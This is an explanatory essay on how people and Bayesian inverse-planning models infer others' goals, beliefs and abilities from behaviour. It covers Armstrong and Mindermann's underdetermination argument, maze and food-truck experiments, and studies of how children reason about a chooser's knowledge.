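# How people infer one another's goals when behaviour fits many explanations

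## Why does behaviour alone not settle what a person wants?

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict what people do by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to them. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. A driver sees a pedestrian pause at the kerb and assumes she is waiting to cross. A parent watches a child push a plate away and concludes that he has had enough. A judgement about what someone is trying to bring about is called a goal attribution. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all study how goals can be inferred from behaviour, and they all face the same difficulty because behaviour usually fits more than one account of what the person wants.

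Suppose a woman leaves her office at lunchtime, walks past a café on the corner and eats at another one ten minutes further on. An onlooker could explain her walk in several ways that differ on what she wants. The most obvious explanation is that she prefers the far café. Or she may not know that the near one is open. She may have once worked next door to the far café and still go there from habit, with no opinion about which is better. Or she may prefer to eat a salad at the near café, and have promised herself to do so, but give in every day to the far café's doughnuts.

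People do come up with this range of explanations when asked. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 people a map on which a figure sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way, even though another doughnut shop was closer to where he started. They asked the participants to write down why. Some thought the figure did not know about the closer shop, some that he liked the distant one better, and some that he was heading for the café and could not resist the doughnuts. Ignorance and preference came up more often than temptation. The sample is small, and the researchers had no separate category for habit, but few answers fell outside the categories they used.

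### Planners, reward functions and policies

A reward function assigns a number to how much an agent values each action in each situation. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never come up. The planner is the rule, biases included, that turns the agent's reward function into her policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. The onlooker sees only parts of π and wants to infer R. The planner has to include everything that can come between wanting and doing, including skill, forgetfulness, weakness of will and, in this scheme, false beliefs. Several pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour equally well, which is called underdetermination.

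Some AI researchers hope to build systems that learn what people want by watching them, which led Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) to ask how many combinations of goals and planning could explain the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they show that every reward function (what an agent wants) is compatible with every policy (how it behaves), given a suitable planner (how it turns wants into behaviour). The paper appeared in the 2018 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the given policy. A woman's walk to a far café is therefore compatible with wanting lunch there, wanting lunch at a nearer café, or even wanting to be struck by lightning on the way.

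Nobody believes in a planner like that, and the natural reply is that a sensible observer prefers simple explanations and would throw it out. The main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann is that a preference for simplicity does not do this. They describe three degenerate pairs, so called because each one fits the policy perfectly while explaining nothing about the person. In the café case they look like this:

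- The woman values all outcomes equally, and her planner sends her to the far café regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does at each moment and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the highest reward on offer. She is perfectly rational and has never made a mistake in her life.
- She gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the lowest reward on offer. She is an anti-rational planner, who reliably does what she likes least.

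All three pairs are very simple, because anyone who has already written down the policy needs only a few more lines to write down any of them. A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about when a person is acting sensibly and when she is making a mistake, seems to need much more, because it has to specify each bias and how strong it is. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get details like that right for every bias and every person. So an observer who favours the simplest pair will tend to choose a degenerate one.

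If we reverse both halves of the reasonable pair, the woman wants the opposite of everything we thought she wanted, and she goes wrong exactly where we thought she went right. Her conduct is the same, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it differs by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs fit, but that the reasonable pair is much more complex is a conjecture, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe for inferring preferences from behaviour. They also grant that how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. Armstrong wrote a plainer version of the argument for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Introducing it, Rohin Shah adds that the proof concerns one particular measure of simplicity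 (the length of the shortest program that produces a thing) and does not clearly carry over to others, though he finds it suggestive. The problem of the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable pair were quite simple, this kind of simplicity would still not distinguish a preference from its opposite.

### Why more observation does not help

Watching the woman for a month instead of one lunchtime, in rain and sunshine and on days when the far café is shut, may still not show what she wants. Yet according to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a lot of research on learning rewards from imperfect people treats their lapses as exploration or learning, which more data will clear up.

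In daily life, more observation often helps, but it settles what a person wants only for an observer who already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she learns. If a colleague mentions that the near café is open and the woman starts eating there, most people will conclude that she had not known. An observer who thought her anti-rational would conclude that she had disliked the near café all along and that, once she knew it was open, she chose it against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore suppose that the observer knows the woman's whole policy: what she would do in any weather, at any price, after hearing any piece of news. He can predict her perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching her, yet every pair that fitted before still fits.

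Armstrong gives the toy example of a machine that presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a switch, the machine moves to a second button, and if the outsider presses the switch again, it moves back. We could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it, that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it, or that the switch changes what it wants. All three explanations fit the facts, even though we know everything about how the machine works.

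Economists and engineers usually have a different problem in mind when they say that behaviour fails to identify preferences, one that arises even if the observer assumes that the agent is rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of things an observer can learn. By their formula, it takes eleven numbers to describe the rewards, beliefs about consequences and discounting of the future of an agent with just two situations and two possible actions in each, but an observer can learn only two numbers from her policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why no amount of data from the agent's surroundings can determine the reward, even when those surroundings and her discounting are known. For example, if the woman enjoys arriving at the street corner and dislikes leaving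 it just as much, she will take the same walk as someone who does not care about the corner.

Some ambiguities about a person's rewards make no practical difference, such as whether the rewards are measured on a scale of one to ten or one to a hundred. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments would resolve others. But it would not resolve the ambiguity that arises when the observer stops assuming that the person acts optimally.

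A person may choose an option out of habit even if she values another more. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as the difference in their value to the person, multiplied by how much attention she pays to that difference, plus a default, which is a pull towards one option unrelated to its value. Suppose a woman chooses a far café over a near one four times in five, which gives log-odds of about 1.4, and set her attention at 1. If she values the far café one unit more than the near one, a default of 0.4 fits her record. If she values it one unit less, a default of 2.4 fits equally well. Another year of lunches would give a better estimate of the 1.4 but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A prior (the probability given to a hypothesis before the observation) can favour one explanation, but the conclusion then depends on that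 prior and not on her behaviour alone.

What an observer can infer about a person's wants from her behaviour depends on what he assumes about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning what is good for her. If he assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice fades with time, he can generally infer her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. If he assumes that she chooses better actions more often according to a fixed formula, he can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visited each situation. Few people would fit the formula exactly, since it requires them to estimate perfectly what every action is worth. An observer can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite research that infers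 what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win, which seems safe.

Looking inside a person's head could provide evidence of what they want beyond their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, using the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure in her brain and saw that it computed odds from the cards, we would say that she wanted the money. But deciding that a given pattern in her brain stands for "probability of winning", and not something else, requires further assumptions.

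### Agreement, accuracy and justification

People face the same problem when they observe one another, yet they constantly judge each other's wants and lapses without much trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these judgements often agree. When a shopper writes down a high social security number and then bids more for chocolate, hardly anyone thinks she wants her bids to match the number; people call it a mistake. If they cannot reach that verdict from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, they must be relying on something else, and they must share it, since many of them reach the same verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions. They are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation cannot establish them.

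The inference seems right to me-too observers and sceptics alike as far as it goes, but it is easy to take it too far.

 

Armstrong and Mindermann write that people do not learn these assumptions from observation. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that observing a person's behaviour cannot show that the assumptions are true of her. It leaves open how people acquire them. A child could pick them up from the way her parents talk about the neighbours, which would explain why the family shares them but not whether they are correct.

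It also matters how much people agree in their judgements of one another. Armstrong and Mindermann stress agreement when they pose the puzzle, but when they argue that the reasonable pair is complex, they stress how much judgements of rationality vary between cultures, within a culture, and even within one person, whose assessment of her own values can shift with the order of the questions. Both can be true if the agreement is partial, but then its extent needs to be measured. Experiments by Evans and colleagues give evidence of both agreement and disagreement. When participants knew that the figure on the map had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and had seen him choose the vegetarian café before, they rated temptation highest as an explanation of his stop for doughnuts. In another experiment, 50 people saw a figure choose the doughnut chain twice and the vegetarian café once, and had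 to say which he preferred. The vegetarian café got 54 per cent, plus or minus 7 points, which is hard to tell from an even split.

Ten colleagues at the office window could all conclude that the woman prefers the far café when in fact she has never noticed that the near one is open. They would agree, since they all make the same attribution, but they would not be accurate. Accuracy requires the attribution to match an independent standard, most often the person's own report. Suppose an eleventh colleague believes that everyone avoids the nearest option out of snobbery, and concludes that she is doing the same. If that does happen to be her reason, he is accurate, but he still lacks justification, meaning a good reason to rely on his assumption.

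A study can easily seem to measure whether inferences about preferences are correct when it only measures whether they match people's inferences. Evans and colleagues built a computer model of preference inference and compared its conclusions with those of their participants. The match is evidence that the model reaches conclusions similar to people's, but not that either is right, because the experiment had no separate record of true preferences to check against. The researchers list finding a better standard as a priority.

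Asking the woman what she wants is a good remedy for most purposes, but her answer is also behaviour, and so part of her policy, just as her walk is. An observer who assumes she is anti-rational, reliably acting against her own wants, can also assume that she reliably misreports them. Taking her at her word requires the normative assumption that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so. This assumption is far more plausible than its rivals. Predicting her answers correctly takes real skill, but it shows what she wants only if the assumption holds for her.

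## How do Bayesian models infer goals from actions?

When a person's behaviour fits several goals, an observer needs assumptions to infer which goal the person has. Bayesian models of goal inference express these assumptions as probabilities, so we can check how much of a conclusion comes from the behaviour and how much from the observer's assumptions. Most of these models use inverse planning, which means they infer a person's goals by working out which goals would have led a planner to act as that person did.

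The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and gives each one a prior. He also assumes a planner, which tells him how probable every action would be for an agent with a given goal. Then he watches what the agent does and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a goal once he has seen the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". He multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one. A goal becomes more probable relative to another when the actions are more likely for someone pursuing the first goal than for someone pursuing the second.

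For the planner, most models use the softmax rule. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, write it in this form:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the value of taking the action and then carrying on towards the goal. If the agent only cares about getting there with as little effort as possible, Q is minus the total effort of the trip. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, when it is high, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is negative, the agent favours worse actions.

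### An agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with goal A to the east and goal B to the west. It can step either way, each step costs 1, β is 1, and the observer thinks both goals are equally likely. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume the agent takes the shortest route to its goal after the first step.

If A is five steps away, an agent that wants A and steps east will take 5 steps in all. If it steps west first, it will take 7, because it has to undo the step. The difference is 2 at any distance, so the odds of stepping east are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. A step east therefore has a probability of 0.881 if the goal is A and 0.119 if the goal is B. After one step east, the observer's probability for A is 0.881. Another step east multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, which raises the probability of A to 0.982.

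These figures depend on the prior. If the observer had thought B nine times as likely as A, perhaps because almost everyone leaves the building by the west door, the probability of A would be 0.45 after one step and 0.86 after two. Further steps would soon make the effect of that prior negligible.

More steps would not correct a wrong assumption about β. If β is −1, the agent favours steps that take it away from its goal, and the same two steps east give A a probability of only 0.018. An observer who thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or −1 learns nothing about the goal however long he watches, because every step that supports "wants A and acts sensibly" equally supports "wants B and acts perversely". If he is initially 99 per cent sure that the agent is sensible, the probability of A reaches 0.972 after two steps but can never exceed that initial 0.99. This is the underdetermination that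 Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in a world with only two goals and two planners.

The rule also cannot separate β from the size of the rewards and costs, because only their product enters it. If each step costs 2 and β is 0.5, a step east towards A still has probability 0.881. A careless agent to whom steps matter a lot therefore behaves like a careful one to whom they matter less. Modellers usually fix one of the two quantities. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which models how people interpret shared meals and other close contact, sets the actors' β to 1 and estimates the weights on rewards and costs. This is harmless if β is in fact positive, but it rules out by assumption the other half of the reversed pair, the person who wants the opposite of what we thought and always goes wrong. Her behaviour would look the same, because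 changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves their product unchanged.

### Aliens in mazes

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) accept that "the inverse problem is ill-posed" and that solving it takes strong prior knowledge. They try to find out what knowledge people use. In their opening example, a woman walking down a street suddenly turns and runs back the other way. She may be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

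Baker and colleagues turned each of these explanations into a prior over goals. In the single-goal model, the agent has one fixed goal, and any detour is noise. In the changing-goal model, the agent has a small chance of switching goals after each move. In the subgoal model, the agent may have to pass through some other point on the way to its final goal. They compared all three with a simple rule based only on the agent's last move, which takes the goal to be whatever the agent moved towards.

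The experimenters told participants, who came from a pool at MIT, that they would see videos of intelligent aliens moving among walls. The first two experiments showed three goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Sixteen people in Experiment 1 watched 99 clips that stopped before the alien reached a goal, and rated how likely each goal was. Another 16 in Experiment 2 saw a longer stretch of the path and rated how likely each goal had been at an earlier point. In Experiment 3, 23 people watched up to four complete trips by one alien to a single marked goal, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The correlations between each model and the average human judgement were as follows.

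| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal earlier | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, the simple rule, which uses only the alien's latest move, does almost as well as the best model because the alien's heading is enough to suggest the right goal in most clips. Their predictions differ when the alien walks round a wall that has a gap in it. An alien bound for B would have cut through the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest moves suited both equally well. The simple rule cannot explain this preference. The preference is good evidence that people consider what the agent would have done if it had wanted something else, although it rests on a small share of the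 clips.

The prior that best matched people's ratings changed from one experiment to the next, which raises the concern that with enough priors to choose from, one is bound to fit. Baker and colleagues' results ease this concern. They calculated how well each prior explained the aliens' paths, without using the human ratings, and in all three experiments the prior that best explained the paths also best matched the ratings. Participants may have worked out from the clips what kind of goals these aliens had. Three experiments are limited evidence, but this check is better than choosing the prior by its fit to the ratings alone.

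The best-fitting β also varied, from 2 in Experiment 1 to 0.5 in Experiment 2 and 5 in Experiment 3. These values reflect what the participants assumed about the aliens, not how rational any real agent is. In Experiment 2, for instance, the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led people to expect more erratic movement.

### Rewards, costs and the options left behind

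The maze models infer which goal an agent has and assume that the goal is worth the trip. People also judge how much someone wants something, which requires considering what she gave up to get it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) call their account of such judgements the naive utility calculus. According to *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017), the account's central claim is that observers expect agents to maximise their rewards minus their costs.

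The woman who walks ten minutes past one café to eat at another must prefer the far café by at least ten minutes' walking, if she weighs rewards against effort correctly and knows her options. If she had stopped at the near café, we would have learnt much less, because she might like it better or might prefer the far one but not enough to walk another ten minutes. So on this account, choices that take effort tell us more about people's preferences. People do reason this way. In the stories that Chen and colleagues used, participants who learnt that two characters had eaten some food concluded that the characters wanted it, and more so when eating it had taken effort.

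What an observer can infer from a choice also depends on the other options available. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) apply the Bayesian approach to choices between options. They invert a model of how someone chooses, just as inverse planning inverts a model of how someone gets somewhere. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a diner loves soup, valuing it at 2 and everything else at 0, or that she likes all dishes the same. With β at 1, if she picks soup over one other dish, the probability that she loves it rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If she picks it over six other dishes, it rises to 0.79. If soup is the only dish available, it stays at 0.5. Two observers who agree about how people choose can therefore still disagree about what she wants if one of them doesn't know what the other options were.

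### Shared burritos and falling blocks

Two studies from 2026 take inverse planning well beyond mazes. Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States, who read short stories about pairs of people. In one, the pair are at a food truck and could share a burrito. They may take turns biting it, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or go without. The model treats the pair as a single planner and gives each option a utility:

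utility = reward − effort − discomfort

Discomfort is the riskiness of the contact multiplied by (1 − intimacy)^γ, where intimacy runs from 0 to 1 and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Discomfort is almost zero for a married couple and close to the full riskiness of the contact for two people who have just met.

Participants rated what they believed before and after learning what the pair did, and the model predicted the change. In some experiments participants knew the pair's relationship and inferred how much they wanted the food, while in others they knew how hungry the pair were and inferred the relationship. Learning that the pair bit from the same burrito made participants think they were close, but less so if the pair were starving or the nearest knife was a long walk away, since hunger or distance could also explain the choice. The model's predictions correlated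 with the average judgements at 0.991 for wants, 0.987 for relationships, and 0.988 for a further set of stories about things like sharing a towel or confiding a secret. The average judgements of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at about 0.997, so the model left little in the averages unexplained. With weights estimated from the food stories alone, the model's correlation on the other stories was still 0.977.

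These fits depend partly on decisions that the researchers made after seeing the data, which they report openly. They had planned to judge the models mainly by how well each predicted individual answers, but later gave priority to the correlation between averages. They also added a term that gives some of the rejected options more weight. Under the original plan, the full model did not reliably beat a version without discomfort in two of the six experiments. Chen and colleagues reply that the planned measure misses the differences between conditions, which are what interest them. The version without discomfort does predict almost no effect of the relationship, whereas people showed a clear one.

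*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) adds the body, which the maze and story models leave out. It models an agent with arms and legs that has to move physical objects. The planner first chooses moves, such as picking up a block or jumping to a platform. It then works out the path of the limbs, with some error, and finally simulates how gravity affects the objects. Plans that use less kinetic energy are more probable, following a formula with the same exponential form as the softmax rule. Simulating gravity matters because a clever builder can make use of gravity, for instance by pulling out one block so that the blocks above drop into place.

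Shah and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants either saw an agent make one move on a pile of blocks and judged which of two finished structures it was aiming for, or saw the starting pile and the finished structure and judged which of two first moves it had made. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.88. In the other two experiments, the correlation was 0.93 when people judged whether an agent had used one hand or two, and 0.91 when they judged how hard an obstacle course would be. A version of the model that did not simulate gravity matched people less well in all three. Only half of the first experiment asked about goals, so most of the evidence concerns how people think about plans in general. The model was also moderately good at predicting how long people took to answer (correlations of −0.54 and −0.59). People were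 slower when the two options were close according to the model, which suggests that it captures something about how people reach their answers as well as which answers they give.

### What a high correlation shows

Like the match that Evans and colleagues found, these correlations show that a model describes how people judge, but not whether people judge correctly, because the aliens and the couples have no real goals to check against. Suppose every agent had a β of −1 while every observer assumed a β of 1. A model with β set to 1 would predict the observers' judgements perfectly, but in the corridor the observers would give A a probability of 0.982 when the correct probability was 0.018.

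Baker and colleagues suggest that people may navigate nearly optimally, in which case an observer who assumes efficient movement will usually be right. In other domains, they say, people's model of one another may be simpler than the truth, as their intuitive physics is simpler than real physics. They leave it to future work to compare people's model of action with how people actually act. When Velez-Ginorio and colleagues assembled their own set of still pictures, each showing where an agent had gone, they removed ten in which the agent broke the principle of rational action. This made sense for their purpose, but it means that the good fit they found is little evidence of how people judge an agent who acts irrationally.

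A high correlation between a model and people's average answers is also weak evidence that individuals agree with one another. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, differences between stories and their versions accounted for only 24 to 50 per cent of the variation in individual answers, depending on the question. The rest was variation among people who answered the same question about the same version of a story. Some of it must come from careless use of a slider, and some may be real disagreement. Averaging removes both, so a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 with the averages even when individual answers vary this much.

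A good fit also doesn't establish which assumptions are right. In their 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues tried the changing-goal model with values of β from 0.25 to 4, and its correlation with people's ratings of the alien's current goal stayed between 0.91 and 0.98. In the corridor, the probability of A after a single step would be 0.62 with β at 0.25 and 0.9997 with β at 4. Correlation mainly measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, so it can stay high even when the model's probabilities are far too extreme.

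The models' fit also doesn't show where people get the planner that the models assume. People may hold a theory that others act efficiently, or they may imagine being in the other person's place and consider what they would do. Baker and colleagues say that their models are compatible with either account. The difference would matter for accuracy, because someone who relies on her own planning should misjudge people who plan differently, even if she has no false theory about them.

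### Who supplies the goals?

In the corridor example, the observer considered only two goals because we specified only two. Suppose we add goal C, further east, and make all three equally likely at the start. After two steps east, A and C each have a probability of 0.495, and B has 0.009. A's probability is about half what it was with two goals, although the agent took the same steps. If the agent were heading for C but we had not listed it, the model would give A a probability of 0.982, and nothing in the output would indicate the error.

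Several of these experiments showed participants the possible answers, which is a serious objection to treating the results as evidence about everyday life. Baker and colleagues marked the goals with letters in two of their experiments, and Shah and colleagues offered two finished structures to choose between. In everyday life nobody labels the options, and much of the difficulty of understanding someone may be thinking of the right goal at all.

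Modellers have responded by letting the computer generate the goals. The subgoal model in the third maze experiment allowed a hidden stop on any square of the grid. With enough hidden stops, however, a model can fit any path. Bayes' rule provides some protection against this if complicated goals start with lower priors. A slight detour is then more likely to be noise than a sign of a hidden stop, but noise becomes an unlikely explanation when the same detour appears from several starting points. People's predictions followed this pattern.

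Velez-Ginorio and colleagues go further and use a small grammar that builds desires out of places and the words "and", "or" and "then". It can produce desires such as "coffee and milk, or else tea, and then a scone", and in principle it can keep combining them without limit. Suppose an agent visits A and then C. Both "A then C" and "A and C" fit, but the model favours "A then C", as did the participants. Someone who wanted both in any order could equally well have started with C, so the observed trip is more probable if the agent wanted that order. Across 19 sets of trips, the model's correlation with the ratings of 33 people was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a version that preferred short descriptions and ignored how likely each desire was to produce the trip.

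These models hold the planner fixed by assuming that the agent acts sensibly, so a preference for goals with short descriptions can weed out far-fetched ones. Simplicity did not help in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, where the planner was also unknown, because it could not establish that the agent acts sensibly.

The grammar resolves only part of the objection. The researchers still chose the three places and the three connecting words, and participants rated only the three desires that the model ranked highest. If people had something quite different in mind, the experiment could not have detected it. Chen and colleagues use a language model for a related task. It reads each story and proposes what else the pair might have done. This removes the hand-made list of actions, but they still decided which wishes and relationships to ask about.

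### Can anyone do the sums?

Exact inference also takes an enormous amount of calculation, yet people judge one another's goals in moments. The observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate goal, and the number of candidates grows rapidly when goals have several parts. Ten errands, for example, can be run in more than 3.6 million orders. If the agent may be mistaken about the world, the observer also has to consider each goal together with each set of beliefs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that optimal planning under that kind of uncertainty is computationally intractable, and they expect any such model to need approximations.

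Shah and colleagues reply that they are describing the problem people solve and make no claim about how they solve it. The mind might approximate the answer with a collection of smaller models. This is a fair defence, and psychologists also use it for ideal models of vision and memory. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any mismatch to the approximation.

A more specific reply is that people consider only a few options at a time. In the model that Chen and colleagues built, the language model typically generates two to four alternatives for each story, which makes the exact calculation easy. The hard part is then finding the right list, because a person who leaves out the true alternative will reach a wrong answer even if they reason correctly. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how people come up with their lists.

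Another possibility is that people mostly use shortcuts. The rule that uses only an alien's last move takes almost no computation and reached 0.96 in the first maze experiment. A person could usually rely on something like it and think harder only when a path looks odd. Her judgments would then match the ideal observer's in easy cases, which probably make up most of daily life, but the full calculation would predict her mistakes poorly.

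## How do people tell not wanting from not knowing and not being able?

Every afternoon, a woman walks past a cupboard in a shared kitchen and never takes the tea on its top shelf. Perhaps she does not want tea, or wants some but does not know it is there, or knows but cannot reach it. She would walk past again tomorrow under any of these explanations, so seeing her do it would not help an observer choose between them. The observer would learn more by removing the possible obstacles and seeing whether she still walks past.

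### Removing one obstacle at a time

Suppose he first thinks the three explanations are equally likely. One day he tells her where the tea is, and she still walks past. She would probably do this if she did not want tea or could not reach it, so we give walking past a probability of 0.9 in both cases. If she had only lacked the information, she would probably have taken some, so we give walking past a probability of 0.1. The next day he puts a stool under the cupboard, and she walks past again. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities in the last column.

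| Explanation | At the start | Passes after hearing where it is | Passes with a stool there | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not want tea | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Did not know about it | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Could not reach it | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

After the first day, not wanting and not being able were still equally likely, at 0.47 each, and only the stool distinguished between them. If she had taken some tea as soon as she heard about it, the probability that she hadn't known about it before would have risen to 0.82.

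The 0.89 depends on whether the observer has thought of every obstacle. Suppose she wants tea but has a sore wrist and cannot lift the kettle. She would then walk past on both days with probability 0.9, just as if she did not want any, and an observer who never considered her wrist would count her behaviour as evidence that she does not want tea. If he does consider it, he can test the possibility by pouring her a cup.

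No such test separates a woman who does not want tea from an anti-rational agent, who wants tea but reliably acts against her wants. The anti-rational agent also walks past with probability 0.9 on both days. If the observer adds her to the list and starts with all four explanations equally likely, both women end at a probability of 0.47, and both will refuse the poured cup. The tests for ignorance and inability work only because the observer assumes that someone who wants tea will take it when she knows about it and is able to.

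### The missing food truck

An observer often cannot intervene, but a person's movements may still reveal what she believed. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve his campus, but there are only two spaces where they can park. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though it appears nowhere in the scene.

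The researchers' model applies Bayes' rule to combinations of beliefs and desires instead of to goals alone. Desires are how much the student values each truck, and beliefs are the probabilities he gives to what might be in the far space. In the model, he notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses his steps by the softmax rule, with a small penalty for each step. An observer has to infer beliefs and desires together because neither alone explains the walk. If the student had wanted Mexican food but known that the truck was away, he would have had no reason to look round the corner. If he had expected the Mexican truck but preferred Korean food, he would have stopped at the near space.

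In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people had to work out from the student's path which food cart stood where, without seeing what he saw. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions and with a rule based only on the direction of movement. The correlations with average human ratings were as follows.

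| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement rule matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did, so those ratings are weak evidence that people reason about plans. The stronger evidence is that one model fits all three kinds of judgement, whereas the researchers had to fit the movement rule's weights separately to each. The 73 scenarios also fall into only seven types, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, so the model could fit those ratings mainly by getting the differences between the seven types right.

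The second experiment is more like the tea cupboard example, because the student may leave a cart he likes if he finds it closed. When he looked into the north hall, then went to the west hall and stayed, participants thought he had probably found the Afghan cart in the west. But they also thought it possible that the Afghan cart was in the north and closed, and that he had settled for Burmese food. They were also unsure about a longer path with several reversals, which many combinations of open and closed carts could explain.

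Like Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, Baker and colleagues left out cases that did not fit the assumption that the agent is rational (five of the 78 scenarios in the first experiment). The results therefore show little about how people interpret someone who acts irrationally. The researchers suspect that people assume too much rationality in some areas of life, and that this is why demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking.

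### What young children understand about ignorance

Even toddlers seem to recognise that someone who fails may still want to succeed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, cite work by Warneken and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds offered to help adults whose actions had failed. Helping makes sense if the adult still wants what she failed to get, but it does not show that the child considered other explanations.

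By the age of four or five, children also understand that people can be wrong about their own tastes. In *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues showed children two puppets who both chose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet knew what the fruits tasted like and the other had never tried them. After a bite, one said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!", and the children had to say which puppet had said what. All 16 thought the puppet who knew the fruits had said "Yum!". Children who took every choice as a sign of liking would have had no reason to prefer that answer.

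Children could also infer what a puppet had known from how she reacted. When they heard which puppet had said "Yuck!", 12 of 16 inferred that this puppet had not known the fruit before, and a repeat with 16 new children gave the same result. In another version, one puppet changed her mind after tasting her fruit, and 15 of 16 children thought she was the one who had never tried it before. These children treated a choice as strong evidence of a preference only when the chooser knew what she was choosing.

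The results are less clear when effort is involved. Two puppets climbed a flight of stairs for a tomato when they could have had corn without climbing, but only one knew about the stairs when they chose. Fourteen of 16 children said that this puppet was the one who really liked tomatoes. In a second condition, the stairs led to the corn instead, and both puppets again chose the tomato. Adults picked the puppet who had not known about the stairs, since the other might only have been avoiding the climb. Children had no clear preference, and nine of 16 picked the puppet who knew. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children of this age handle one simple explanation better than several competing ones. That is plausible, but with 16 children per condition, the difference between conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

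### Wanting something and failing to get it

People also fail to get what they want because they plan badly or give in to temptation. An observer who expects only random slips will tend to mistake a systematic failure for a lack of desire. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

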